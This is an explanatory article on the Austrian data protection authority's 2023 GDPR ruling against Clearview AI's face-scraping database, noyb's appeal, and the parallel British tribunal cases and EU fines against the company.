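# The Austrian Data Protection Authority's 2023 ruling against Clearview AI

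## What does Clearview AI do, and how did the complaint reach the Austrian authority?

In May 2023 the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (DSB), ruled that the US company Clearview AI had unlawfully processed photographs of one man's face. It ordered the company to erase his data and name a representative in the European Union, but did not fine it or impose a general ban covering everyone else in Austria. The Vienna-based privacy organisation noyb, which represented the man, appealed, and in January 2025 a court told the authority to decide again on the ban.

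Clearview AI sells a face search service. A customer uploads a photograph of someone and gets back other photographs of that person from the web, with links to the pages where they appeared. According to noyb, the company tried to work largely out of public view until the New York Times reported on it in 2020. To make these searches possible, Clearview collects photographs of faces in advance, mostly of people who have no dealings with the company. The Austrian complaint concerned that collection.

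### From a web page to a search result

In its complaint of May 2021, noyb described the system in five steps.

1. An automated program, known as a scraper, goes through public websites and copies the images in which it detects a human face. It copies metadata along with them, meaning information attached to an image, such as its title or the address of the page.
2. Clearview stores the images and the metadata indefinitely. A photograph stays in the database even after the source page has gone.
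3. Software analyses each face and converts it into a vector, which here is a list of 512 numbers.
4. The software hashes the vectors, which means that it computes a short code from each, and uses the codes to index the database.
5. When a customer uploads a photograph, the software converts that face into a vector in the same way, looks for stored vectors that resemble it, and returns the matching images with their links.

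The face vector is what makes the photographs searchable. Two pictures of the same person can differ in almost every pixel, because the light, the angle and the person's age have changed, so a direct comparison of the image files would be useless. Face recognition software gets round this with a model whose training has taught it to give similar numbers to pictures of the same face and dissimilar numbers to pictures of different faces. Each vector can then be treated as a point in a space with 512 dimensions, and likeness becomes distance. A common measure for two vectors *a* and *b* is

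d(a, b) = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₅₁₂ − b₅₁₂)²]

A small distance suggests the same person. The index first narrows the search to a group of likely candidates, so the software doesn't have to calculate the distance for every stored face.

A person's name comes from the linked pages, such as a social media profile or a staff list, rather than from the calculation, which is why the metadata matter so much. The European Data Protection Board's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023), a summary published at the DSB's request, lists media outlets, social media and online videos among the sources of the images. It also lists image tags, geolocation and source pages among the details that can add to a person's profile. The results are only probable matches. According to the IAPP's *Clearview AI now features 20 billion facial images* (2022), a news item from an association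 of privacy professionals, Clearview had come under scrutiny because its software had misidentified people, most notably people of colour.

### How large the database is and who uses it

The published figures for the size of the database mostly come from Clearview itself, and they refer to images, not people. At the time of the complaint, the company claimed more than 3 billion facial images, according to Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*. In March 2022, while the Austrian case was pending, Clearview announced 20 billion. The DSB put the number at 30 billion when it decided in May 2023, so the database had grown roughly tenfold during the two-year proceedings.

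The database has kept growing since. Hoan Ton-That, then Clearview's chief executive, put the total at 50 billion images in 2024, up from 40 billion in November 2023, according to *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images* on the trade site Biometric Update. By October 2025 the company was claiming more than 60 billion, according to both noyb and Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations*. Biometric Update's company profile, *Clearview AI*, now lists "70+ billion public images". On the day of the Austrian decision, noyb wrote in *Clearview AI data use deemed illegal in Austria, however no fine issued* (2023) that Clearview was aiming for 100 billion, to make almost every person in the world identifiable.

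Most of Clearview's known customers are American police forces and federal agencies. The IAPP reported in March 2022 that the company had 3,100 law enforcement clients in the United States, including the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. Private companies have used the software too, and noyb names Walmart and Bank of America. One of the newer contracts is with US Customs and Border Protection, and its statement of work dates from February 2026. FedScoop, a news site on US government technology, reported that the contract covers one year and 15 software licences. The price is $225,000, according to a Wired report cited in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported ICE contracts with Clearview AI for facial recognition technology*.

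Clearview AI's product may soon do more than match faces. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes an experimental tool that could also automatically research a person's online identity, background and associates as part of a search.

None of these customers is in Austria. When the complaints became public in 2021, Clearview replied that it had never had a contract with any EU customer and that its product was not available to them. The IAPP's *EU advocacy groups file claims against Clearview AI* quotes this statement. noyb did not dispute it for Austria, but objected to what Clearview did with facial images of people in Austria, wherever its customers were.

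### The law behind the complaint

The complaint relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The GDPR protects personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable living person. This includes a photograph of a recognisable face, even without a name. "Processing" covers nearly anything done with such data, including collecting, storing, comparing and deleting them. Most duties fall on the controller, the person or company that decides why and how to process the data. noyb argued that Clearview is the controller of its database because it chose to build the database and decides what goes in.

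Article 5 sets out general principles that a controller must follow. Processing must be lawful, fair and transparent. A controller that collects data for one purpose may not reuse them for an incompatible one (purpose limitation), and it may not hold more data than its purpose requires (data minimisation). Article 6 also requires every act of processing to have a legal basis from a closed list. Consent is on that list, but Clearview had not asked the people in the photographs. The obvious candidate for a private company in that position is "legitimate interests" under Article 6(1)(f), which requires weighing the controller's interests against those of the person concerned.

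Article 9 is stricter. It prohibits processing sensitive kinds of data, including biometric data used to identify someone, unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. Biometric data are derived from bodily features that identify a person. An ordinary holiday photograph does not count merely because it shows a face, but a face vector computed to find that face again does. Legitimate interests are not among the exceptions in Article 9. The exception for data that the person has "manifestly made public" looks more promising for a company that collects only public pictures, and much of the legal argument about Clearview concerns whether a photograph on an open web page meets that description.

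Under Article 3(2), the GDPR can apply to a company with no office in the EU if the company offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour there. Clearview had no European customers, so the regulation could cover it only if it monitored the behaviour of people in the EU. Article 27 requires many companies covered by Article 3(2) to appoint a representative, a person or firm in the EU whom authorities and individuals can contact.

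Individuals can ask a controller whether it holds data about them and obtain a copy (the right of access, Article 15), and in certain circumstances they can demand erasure (Article 17). If they believe a controller is breaking the law, they can complain to their national authority under Article 77. An authority that finds a violation can choose among the corrective powers in Article 58(2), which include erasure orders, bans on processing and fines.

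### Five complaints on one day

People don't see it happen when a scraper copies their photographs. According to the EDPB summary, the Austrian complainant learned that Clearview was processing images of him by sending the company an access request. Anyone in Europe can do the same. In 2021, Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group, told its readers that they could ask Clearview whether their face was in the database and demand deletion.

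noyb filed the man's complaint with the DSB on 27 May 2021. On the same day Privacy International, a British organisation, filed with the authorities in France and the UK, the Hermes Center filed in Italy, and Homo Digitalis filed in Greece. Individuals had complained about Clearview before, and the authorities in Hamburg and Sweden had each taken action on their own. The groups wanted a coordinated response instead, because the scraper takes no notice of borders.

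They also had a procedural reason for going to five authorities. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", if a company has its main establishment in one EU country, that country's authority normally leads the case and the other authorities concerned take part. If a company has no establishment in the EU, there is no lead authority. The DSB then conducts the proceedings alone, according to its annual report, *Datenschutzbericht 2023* (2024). A win in Vienna would therefore not bind the authority in Rome or Athens. The UK had already left the EU, so the British complaint made the same arguments under the Data Protection Act 2018 and the UK GDPR, the near-identical version of the GDPR that the country kept.

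According to Privacy International, the groups all argued in their complaints that the GDPR applies because Clearview processes European residents' data on a mass scale. They said that Clearview had no consent and could not rely on legitimate interests, and that the people in the photographs had not "manifestly made public" their biometric data in the sense of Article 9. They also alleged breaches of transparency and purpose limitation. They argued that European police forces could not lawfully use the tool either, because the separate EU directive on data processing by law enforcement requires a basis in law, necessity and proportionality. The evidence consisted of several people's access requests and Privacy International's technical and legal analyses.

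### How Austria handles a complaint

The Datenschutzbehörde (DSB), Austria's data protection authority, describes its complaint procedure as adversarial. It decides impartially between a complainant and a respondent, much as a court would. The complainant must set out, in German, a defined set of facts involving identifiable parties, so a short informal letter is not enough. Anyone who alleges a breach of the right of access or erasure must also prove that they first exercised that right with the controller. The DSB applies these requirements strictly and rejects complaints if the complainant does not correct defects in time.

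Article 31 also requires the respondent, as a controller, to cooperate with the authority, and controllers can be fined for failing to do so. But a fine for the underlying violation requires separate penal proceedings. At the end of a complaint, the DSB regularly considers whether to open them.

Complainants do not need a lawyer. Under Article 80(1), they can have a non-profit organisation represent them if data protection is among its statutory purposes, and noyb represented the complainant in this case. Article 80(2) lets member states allow such organisations to complain without a mandate from anyone affected. Austria has not taken up that option, so noyb could not bring a complaint in its own name on behalf of everyone in Austria whose face Clearview had collected. It had to act for a particular person, and the case was formally about his data. The DSB can also investigate a company on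 its own initiative.

### The file from 2021 to 2023

The regulators had three months to respond, according to Privacy International. noyb's case log records a confirmation from the DSB on 4 October 2021, just over four months after the filing. Clearview made its first submission on 2 December 2021, and noyb replied on 31 December. Clearview made a second submission on 4 April 2022, and noyb replied eight days later. Clearview was therefore taking part in the Austrian proceedings at this stage, although noyb has since accused it of ignoring European authorities.

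After that, the log has no entries for a year. The DSB was short of staff in this period. It had 57 employees at the end of 2023, and each of its lawyers was handling 108 cases on average, which the authority said made timely work difficult. It is unclear whether this explains the delay in the Clearview case. When noyb asked the DSB about the status of the case on 24 April 2023, the authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the UK had already ruled against the company.

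The DSB answered on 9 May that a decision would follow soon. noyb's log and the EDPB summary date the decision to 10 May, while the DSB's annual report dates it to 9 May. The DSB found for the complainant almost two years after the filing.

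## Why did the authority find the processing unlawful, and does EU law reach a US company?

The DSB upheld the complaint in case D130.703. It found that Clearview had violated the GDPR's ban on processing biometric data (Article 9), had no legal basis for the processing (Article 6) and had broken three of the general principles in Article 5. It published its reasons in two short summaries, one in its annual report and one in English on the EDPB's website. The DSB says it generally enters a decision in RIS, the Austrian legal database, only if nobody challenges it before the Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, BVwG). noyb challenged this decision within a month.

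### Turning a face into numbers

To make its database searchable, Clearview had scanned the man's face, extracted the features that identify him and translated them into vectors. According to the EDPB summary, the DSB classed this as processing of special categories of data, the sensitive kinds that Article 9 of the GDPR protects. It found that none of the exceptions in Article 9(2) applied.

Article 9 applies once Clearview's software has computed a person's vector, because the company then holds biometric data, whether or not a customer ever searches for that person. This part of the case is fairly uncontroversial. A British tribunal that ruled for Clearview in 2023 on other grounds also held that the vectors were special category data, according to the ruling as quoted in the Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

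Because of this classification, Clearview could not rely on legitimate interests to justify its processing. Two months later, the DSB applied the same rule to a rescue organisation that had used data from an emergency call-out to send the patient a fundraising letter. The DSB treated the data as health data, which Article 9 also protects, and rejected the organisation's legitimate interests argument for that reason alone.

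### Privacy against commercial interests

The DSB also reasoned that even if Article 9 did not cover some or all of the man's data, Clearview would still have needed a legal basis under Article 6. The DSB considered legitimate interests the only possible basis.

This basis requires weighing the two sides' interests. The DSB described Clearview's as purely commercial and the intrusion into the man's privacy as serious, and concluded that his interests clearly prevailed. This finding would still support the decision if a court disagreed about Article 9.

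Clearview could object that its searches help the police find criminals and identify victims. Article 6(1)(f) lets a controller rely on the interests of third parties, which might include Clearview's customers. The DSB's summaries do not explain how it dealt with that argument, if Clearview made it. But even a strong interest in solving crimes would not have justified processing the vectors.

### Why it did not matter that the photographs were public

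The GDPR has no general exemption for public data. It protects a photograph on an open web page in the same way as one in a private album, except where a particular rule treats public data differently. Clearview could say that it had copied only what anyone could see, but that alone would not exempt it. The British tribunal found that Clearview's scrapers do not get past passwords. Its in-house scraper also skips websites that use a standard file to exclude search engines, although its contractors' scrapers ignore such files.

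The "manifestly made public" exception in Article 9 applies only if the person concerned published the data, but a newspaper or a friend may have posted the picture. Even someone who uploads a photograph of himself has published a photograph and not a face vector, as noyb and its partners argued in their complaints. In its summary, the DSB rejected the Article 9(2) exceptions as a group, so it is unclear which of these points it found decisive.

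The DSB also relied on purpose limitation, in Article 5(1)(b), finding that Clearview's processing served a completely different purpose from the original publication of the man's data. A sports club, for instance, puts a member's photograph on its website to show visitors who belongs to the club, not to help foreign police forces identify him. Clearview could argue that Article 5(1)(b) restricts reusing data for an incompatible purpose, and that it collected the photographs for face searches from the start. The DSB evidently compared Clearview's purpose with that of the original publication. If only the purpose of Clearview's own collection counted, a company could avoid the rule by taking data from someone else's website.

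The fact that information is already public can count in a company's favour when the DSB weighs interests. In January 2023 the DSB rejected a well-known artist's demand that the American operator of an online encyclopaedia delete the entry about him. The entry was accurate, the same information was available on other websites, and the DSB considered the intrusion minor and outweighed by the public's interest in the information. Clearview's case differed in nearly all of these respects. The complainant was one of a vast number of people whose faces the company had collected, and its database not only repeats what a web page shows but also lets a stranger with a photograph find the page.

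### Collection without notice and storage without end

The DSB also found a breach of Article 5(1)(a), which requires lawful, fair and transparent processing. The summary does not give separate reasons for each requirement. The lack of transparency is the easiest to see, because the man learned of the processing only by asking Clearview.

Finally, the DSB held that keeping the data permanently breached the principle of data minimisation in Article 5(1)(c). It did not list Article 5(1)(e), the GDPR's separate rule on storage periods, among the breaches. Permanent storage is central to Clearview's product because a match may come from an old photograph. The British tribunal received an estimate in 2022 that the database was growing by 75 million images a day.

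A valid legal basis would not have cured these breaches. In the rescue organisation's case, the DSB cited settled case law of the EU's Court of Justice that requires a controller both to have a legal basis and to comply with all the principles in Article 5.

### The two orders

The DSB ordered Clearview to erase the complainant's personal data and to designate a representative in the EU. The erasure order applies only to him, and the DSB declined to issue a general ban. noyb expected the representative to make it easier for people in the EU to exercise their rights.

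The order to appoint a representative also implies that the DSB considered Clearview subject to the GDPR through Article 3(2), because Article 27 applies only to companies covered by that provision.

### Can a company without European customers be subject to the GDPR?

Clearview has disputed this in several countries. It says it has no office or customers in the EU, which would be a good defence under Article 3(2)(a), the provision on offering goods or services. The DSB used this provision in the encyclopaedia case because the operator clearly aimed its service at German-speaking readers, whereas Clearview offers nothing to the people in its database.

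Under Article 3(2)(b), it doesn't matter where the customers are. The processing need only be "related to" the monitoring of people's behaviour, as far as that behaviour takes place in the EU. Clearview's better argument is that it doesn't monitor anyone, because matching faces identifies people without showing what they do.

According to noyb, the DSB found that EU law applies because Clearview uses its software to monitor the behaviour of people in Austria. The DSB did not explain this step in its summaries, but the Hamburg data protection authority had already set out a fuller argument in a letter of January 2021 (HmbBfDI, 2021). It wrote that behaviour is monitored when someone records it in a targeted manner and stores it as personal data, even if the recording is not systematic and whatever the motive. A database of scraped photographs easily meets this definition, provided that a photograph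 shows behaviour at all.

Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) had also made another argument. In *Auskunftsheranziehungsbescheid gegen Clearview AI erlassen*, a notice about an order requiring Clearview to answer questions, it pointed out that the company used cookies to observe the users of its app, some of whom might be in the EU. That argument depends on Clearview having users in Europe, so it would not have helped the Austrian complainant, who was in the database without ever having used the service.

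### The British case

British judges have examined Clearview's objection most fully. Their rulings do not bind the DSB or the Austrian courts, since the UK has left the EU. But Article 3(2)(b) has the same structure in the UK GDPR, and the judges also had to interpret the EU version because the case covers processing from before the end of 2020, when the EU regulation still applied in the UK.

The British case began when the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection regulator, issued Clearview an enforcement notice and a penalty notice for £7,552,800, then worth €9 million, both dated 18 May 2022. The ICO found breaches of Articles 5, 6 and 9, as the DSB later did, and of several others, including those on informing people and on access and erasure. Between June 2019 and March 2020, Clearview had given a free trial or test access to what it called a small number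 of British clients, who ran 721 searches. By the time of the notices, its clients were in the United States and countries such as Panama, Brazil and Mexico.

Clearview appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the regulator's decisions. The tribunal dealt first with jurisdiction and ruled for the company in October 2023, although it rejected most of Clearview's argument about monitoring.

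The tribunal first considered the word "behaviour" and suggested that a description of someone's behaviour will contain a verb. Behaviour includes where a person is, what they are doing and whom they associate with, but not their height or name. The sample search results in evidence showed whether people smoked, what work they did and whether the police had arrested them. The tribunal thought that identifying a person would not be enough to count as monitoring, but Clearview's clients also used the results to find people, draw conclusions about them and decide what to do next. Even a single search could count as monitoring.

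The tribunal did not think Clearview itself monitored anyone. Its software computes vectors from faces and groups similar ones together, which the tribunal called an automated, mathematical exercise that reveals nothing about what a person does. But Article 3(2)(b) requires only that the processing be related to monitoring. Clearview built and ran the database solely so that its clients could use it, and the tribunal considered that connection close enough. Otherwise, it reasoned, companies could escape the law by having one firm process the data and another do the monitoring.

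There was less evidence on whether anyone was monitoring people's behaviour in the UK. The tribunal thought the software would inevitably compare uploaded faces with the vectors of people in the UK. It accepted that a foreign police force investigating crimes in its own country was less likely to get a British resident as a match. But clients might also investigate international crime, and the tribunal concluded that monitoring of behaviour in the UK was more likely than not.

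Clearview won on a different point, the regulation's material scope, meaning the kinds of activity it covers. Article 2(2)(a) of the GDPR excludes processing in the course of an activity outside the scope of EU law. Clearview served foreign state bodies engaged in law enforcement and national security, so the tribunal held that its processing fell outside both the EU regulation and its British counterpart, and that the ICO had no power to issue the notices.

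### The reversal in 2025

The ICO appealed, and in October 2025 three judges of the Upper Tribunal set that ruling aside. According to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the regulator succeeded on three of its four grounds.

On material scope, Clearview had argued that its processing "intersects" with the work of its clients, who carry out typical functions of a state. Regulating the company, it said, would therefore interfere with foreign governments and breach comity, the respect that states owe to one another's sovereignty. The Upper Tribunal rejected this argument. It held that Article 2(2)(a) excludes only activities over which the EU's member states have kept control for themselves, so a private company does not become exempt by selling to a foreign police force. The tribunal also departed from the ICO's position, which was that the exclusion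 covers every matter outside the EU's powers.

The Upper Tribunal went further than the lower tribunal on monitoring. It saw Article 3(2)(b) as a response to large-scale data collection and read it broadly. In its view, monitoring doesn't require a human to be watching, and it can include automatically collecting, sorting and storing data with a view to later profiling, even if another controller does the profiling. The judges also agreed that a company can fall under the provision because its processing relates to monitoring by its clients.

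This wider reading fits the Austrian complaint better than the lower tribunal's. The complainant knew that Clearview held images of him, but there is no public indication that any customer had searched for him. Clearview could therefore argue that nobody had monitored him if monitoring begins only with a customer's search, but that argument fails if monitoring can begin when Clearview collects the images.

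The reading could also be too wide. Search engines collect and sort web pages automatically too, and many of those pages show what people do. The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that, under the judgment, merely collecting and holding data might not amount to monitoring, and that it mattered both that Clearview's data included behavioural material and why the company collected the data. A search engine might still have trouble showing that its own activity isn't monitoring.

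The Upper Tribunal did not decide whether Clearview had broken the law or whether the ICO's findings and fine should stand, as RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026) explains. It sent those questions back to the First-tier Tribunal and told it to treat the ICO as having had jurisdiction.

### The appeal of 2026

Clearview obtained permission to appeal in December 2025, and the Court of Appeal scheduled the hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes three grounds of appeal. Its account relies on the written argument of Privacy International, which is supporting the ICO.

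The first issue is whether Clearview itself monitors behaviour. If it does, Privacy International says the appeal must fail, because the company does not claim immunity for its own activities. If it does not, the court has to decide whether its processing is related to monitoring by its clients. If it is, Clearview can still argue that the processing is exempt as part of a service to foreign states. Clearview therefore needs to win on the first issue and at least one of the other two.

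*Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview told the court its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business. The First-tier Tribunal's findings give some reason to doubt the second claim. After a legal settlement in May 2022, Clearview blocked searches of photographs whose location data placed them in Illinois. It also stopped computing vectors for images from websites with words such as "Chicago" in their addresses. Clearview continued to operate, so it can exclude at least some of a territory's images without closing. Excluding them thoroughly would be much harder, because by the company's estimate only 2% of its images carried location data.

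No judgment had been reported by early December 2026. If Clearview won, the ICO's case would end unless the regulator appealed successfully, but the Austrian decision would remain in force. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret Article 3(2)(b) in a way that binds the authorities and courts of every member state.

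## Why was there no fine and no general ban, and what did the appeal change?

In May 2023, the DSB did not fine Clearview or impose a ban covering everyone in the country, although other European authorities had used both measures against the company. noyb said the lack of a fine was surprising. Austrian procedure explains much of it, because the DSB does not impose fines in complaint proceedings. The lack of a general ban is harder to explain, and noyb's appeal concerned whether the DSB should have ordered one.

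### Fines need a case of their own

The Datenschutzbehörde describes its complaint procedure as, in a sense, the civil-law side of its work. A fine requires an administrative penal case, in which the company is the accused.

According to the DSB's *Datenschutzbericht 2024* (2025), the authority also keeps the staff who run penal cases separate from its other case-handling departments. The aim is for them to be impartial towards a company that their colleagues may already have ruled against.

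A fine against Clearview would have come in a later, separate decision, as it did in a case about a restaurant. Two current or former employees complained about cameras that permanently filmed the kitchen where they worked. The DSB upheld their complaints, then opened a penal case against the operator and fined it €20,000 on 7 December 2023.

In May 2023, however, a penal case against a company could not have gone ahead. The DSB and the Federal Administrative Court (BVwG) had suspended all such cases against companies and other legal persons until the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) decided case C-807/21, which concerned the German housing company Deutsche Wohnen. One question in that case was whether national law may require the authority to attribute a violation to an identified individual before it can fine a company.

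On 5 December 2023 the CJEU held that national law may not make a GDPR fine against a legal person conditional on first attributing the infringement to an identified natural person. The DSB announced that it would no longer apply the provisions of Austria's Data Protection Act that set this condition. It resumed the suspended proceedings and issued 19 penal decisions against legal persons before the end of the month.

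The suspension is a likely reason the DSB did not fine Clearview, but the DSB does not give this reason in its published summaries of the case. A general reluctance to fine large American companies is a less likely reason. The DSB was among the authorities that objected when the Irish regulator proposed to act against Meta, but not fine it, for transferring Facebook data to the United States. The European Data Protection Board ruled against the Irish regulator in April 2023, and the regulator then fined Meta €1.2 billion.

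In 2023 the DSB imposed 55 fines totalling €254,075, an average of about €4,600. The French, Italian and Greek authorities had each fined Clearview €20 million, nearly 80 times the DSB's total for the year.

### Did a penal case follow?

The suspension cannot explain why no fine has become public since December 2023. In *Deutsche Wohnen*, the CJEU held that an authority may fine a company only for an intentional or negligent violation. A company meets that standard if it could not have been unclear about whether its conduct was unlawful, even if it did not realise that it was breaking the GDPR. By the end of 2023, four EU authorities had ruled against Clearview. The company could cite a British tribunal's ruling in its favour from October 2023, but that ruling came after the processing that the DSB had found unlawful.

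There is no public sign that the DSB ever opened a penal case against Clearview. noyb's case log lists none, and the DSB's latest activity report, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026), presents ten selected penal decisions, none with Clearview in the title. One of them, from August 2025, punished a failure to follow a DSB order, so the authority does sometimes fine people or companies for disobeying it.

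The published decisions are only a selection, so there may be an unpublished case. But in February 2025 noyb urged the DSB to investigate an offence, which suggests that noyb knew of no such investigation.

### Erasing data and banning their collection

Article 58(2)(g) lets an authority order a company to erase data it holds, while Article 58(2)(f) lets it restrict or ban the processing itself. Clearview continually copies public web pages, so after erasing every photograph of the complainant, it could collect the same ones again the following week unless something other than the erasure order stopped it.

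On the day of the decision, noyb wrote that Clearview was no longer allowed to process the man's biometric data. That follows from the finding that the processing was unlawful, but the EDPB summary does not list a separate order to stop.

Keeping one person out of the database permanently is also technically difficult. The software would have to recognise each new photograph of him to discard it, which would probably require keeping his face vector, but the erasure order covers that vector too. A ban on collecting photographs of people in Austria would be hard to apply because Clearview often cannot tell from an image where the person lives.

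### One complainant or everyone in Austria?

noyb's main objection was that the DSB had protected only one person. Felix Mikolasch, a data protection lawyer at noyb, said that everyone else in Austria was probably in the same position as the complainant. Clearview's processing, he added, now seemed to be illegal only if someone complained about it.

The DSB's reasoning supports him. In its summaries, neither its findings nor its weighing of the two sides' interests relied on anything that distinguished the man from other people whose faces Clearview has collected.

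In the appeal, the DSB replied that there was no right to obtain a ban in this case, according to noyb's log. On this view, which fits the adversarial nature of the complaint procedure, a complainant can ask the authority to protect his own data but cannot demand an order protecting other people. This leaves open whether a ban would be a good idea. The DSB could still issue one on its own initiative, and according to noyb it had said it might do so later.

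The DSB does issue orders that protect people who never complained. In August 2023, while the Clearview appeal was pending, it acted on an anonymous tip and banned the operation of 30 cameras in an apartment building, which protected all the residents and their visitors. That was an own-initiative investigation, and the DSB opened 765 of those in 2023. It can also add an order on its own initiative in a complaint case, as it did in another case that year.

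The DSB therefore probably chose not to impose a general ban. It may have had good reasons, such as doubts about whether Clearview could comply, but it did not explain them in its summaries.

### The precedent in Hamburg

noyb had already had this argument with a German authority. Matthias Marx, a Hamburg resident and member of the Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers, discovered that Clearview had a biometric profile of him. He asked the Hamburg data protection authority to have both his photographs and the profile deleted. After more than 11 months, in January 2021, the authority told Clearview that it intended to order the deletion of the profile, which consisted of mathematical hash values computed from his face. Clearview had until 12 February to comment.

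The authority's intended order did not require Clearview to delete the photographs. This was a serious gap, because Clearview could have computed a new profile from any photograph it kept. The order would also have protected only Marx. In *Clearview AI deemed illegal in the EU, but only partial deletion ordered* (2021), noyb argued that any European authority could issue a general order, and that without one, every European would have to complain separately about a practice that was already illegal.

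The Austrian order went further than Hamburg's for the complainant, since it covered all of his personal data, including his photographs, but it offered other people no more protection than Hamburg's had.

### The appeal and a German savings bank

noyb appealed on 6 June 2023 and argued that the DSB should have ordered a ban instead of deletion. The case reached the BVwG a month later, and noyb answered the DSB's argument about the lack of a right to a ban on 28 July. In April 2024 the court suspended the proceedings to wait for the CJEU's judgment in case C-768/21.

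That case came from the German state of Hesse and concerned a much smaller violation. A savings bank employee had looked at a customer's data several times without authorisation. The bank disciplined her, and she confirmed in writing that she had not copied or shared the data. The bank did not inform the customer, because its data protection officer saw no high risk to him. When he found out and complained, the Hessian authority decided not to take measures against the bank. He went to court, arguing that the authority should have fined the bank.

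The administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether an authority that finds a violation must always take action under Article 58(2), according to Mondaq's *Case C-768/21 Land Hessen*. On 26 September 2024 the CJEU answered that it need not. According to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-768/21* (2024), an authority may refrain from using a corrective power, in particular a fine, if the controller has already taken the necessary measures on its own initiative.

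However, the CJEU limited this discretion in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2024). An authority may refrain from a measure only if it is not appropriate, necessary or proportionate to remedy the problem and ensure full enforcement of the GDPR. The court treated complete inaction after a violation as exceptional, for example when a controller generally had proper safeguards in place and, once it learned of the violation, promptly ended it and prevented a repetition.

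The DSB could rely on this judgment to defend its choice of measures. It had issued two orders, which was more than the Hessian authority had done. If an authority may sometimes do nothing, it can hardly be obliged to choose the most severe measure each time. The DSB could also argue that it had found unlawful processing of one man's data, and that erasure remedied it.

noyb drew the opposite conclusion. In October 2024 it told the BVwG that the CJEU's case law made a ban necessary. Its log does not set out the argument, but the differences between the two companies help its case. The savings bank had dealt with one employee's misconduct, whereas Clearview's violations were part of its ordinary business, and it continued to expand its database. The exception for a controller that puts matters right itself would not cover such a company.

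The judgment does not settle the Austrian dispute, because the Hessian case was about whether an authority may do nothing, not whether it may choose a narrow order over a broad one. It helps noyb most on the complainant's own data, since erasure alone may not end the violation if Clearview can collect his photographs again. It offers less support for a ban covering everyone in Austria, because the savings bank's customer was asking for action over his own data. A duty to enforce the GDPR fully may require an authority to protect other people, but that doesn't necessarily mean one complainant can insist on it.

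### The ruling of January 2025

On 31 January 2025 the BVwG upheld noyb's appeal and ordered the DSB to decide again on the application to ban Clearview's data processing. The court did not impose a ban itself.

noyb's log gives the outcome but not the court's reasons. The BVwG may have found that the DSB was wrong to reject the application merely because the complainant had no right to a ban. It may also have accepted that the DSB had a choice but found that it had not justified its decision properly. Either reason would explain why the court sent the question back. The outcome is difficult to reconcile with the view that a complainant cannot apply for a ban at all, since the DSB would then have had nothing to decide again. But it does not establish that noyb is entitled to one.

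It is also unclear how broad a ban the court had in mind. The log refers to banning "the data processing of Clearview", which could mean processing any data about people in Austria or only the complainant's data.

Austria has not banned Clearview, though some reports say it has. In May 2023, Biometric Update's *Clearview has a regulatory friend in Austria* reported that there was neither a fine nor a national ban, and Privacy International gives the same account. The mistake may come from noyb's statement that Clearview could no longer process the complainant's data, which can be misread as a general ban although it concerns only one person. The 2025 ruling did not impose a ban either, because it only reopened the question.

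### The reopened case

The DSB resumed the case within a week of the BVwG's ruling instead of challenging the ruling before Austria's Supreme Administrative Court. On 7 February 2025 it asked whether Clearview had deleted the complainant's data or was still processing them. The DSB had ordered the erasure 21 months earlier, so the question suggests it had no reliable confirmation that Clearview had complied.

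The answer could affect the new decision. If Clearview had erased the data and not collected them again, the DSB could argue under C-768/21 that the complainant no longer needed a ban. If Clearview was still processing them, the erasure order had failed and the case for a ban would be much stronger. The answer makes little difference for other people in Austria, since the erasure order never covered them. The DSB may therefore have been considering a ban limited to the complainant, although one question is weak evidence of this.

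noyb replied on 17 February and used the same submission to call for an investigation of an offence. Its log does not reveal whether the data were gone. In May 2026 the log still ended with that entry, and the decisions that the DSB selected for its activity report on 2025 include no new one on Clearview. No decision on the ban had become public by early December 2026. noyb had meanwhile tried another route, filing a criminal complaint against Clearview in October 2025, as Reuters reported.

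## What did other countries order, and can any of it be enforced?

Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands went further than Austria. Between 2022 and 2024 their data protection authorities imposed fines and penalties of €95.7 million on Clearview and ordered it to stop unlawfully processing the data of people in their countries. There is no public sign that Clearview has paid any of the money.

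### Why there was no joint decision

Because Clearview has no establishment in the EU, the one-stop shop did not apply and each authority decided only for its own country. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, set out this reasoning in its *Restricted Committee Deliberation No. SAN-2022-019 of 17 October 2022 concerning CLEARVIEW AI* (2022).

The authorities still exchanged information, and the CNIL relied on what its counterparts sent. Clearview could get a single lead authority by setting up a main establishment in the EU, but that would also give regulators assets to seize.

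The table lists the decisions in order, with the latest public information on compliance.

| Country | Date | Fine | Ban or deletion order | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | Ban and erasure for people in Italy | Fine unpaid and data not deleted as of April 2025 |
| UK | May 2022 | £7,552,800 (about €9 million) | Stop processing and delete UK residents' data | Under appeal |
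| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Ban and deletion for people in Greece | Fine unpaid as of April 2025 |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in overdue penalties (April 2023) | Ban on processing without a legal basis and deletion for people in France | Fine unpaid as of April 2025; no proof of compliance by the deadline |
| Austria | May 2023 | None | Erasure of one complainant's data | Unclear; ban question reopened in 2025 |
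| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million | Four orders to end the violations, with penalties of up to €5.1 million | Fine unpaid as of April 2025 |

### Similar findings, different orders

The law firm Clifford Chance's commentary *The reach of GDPR and the breadth of behavioural monitoring* (2025) lists the French, Hamburg, Dutch, Italian and Austrian data protection authorities as having considered Clearview subject to the GDPR. The Greek authority also applied the GDPR to Clearview.

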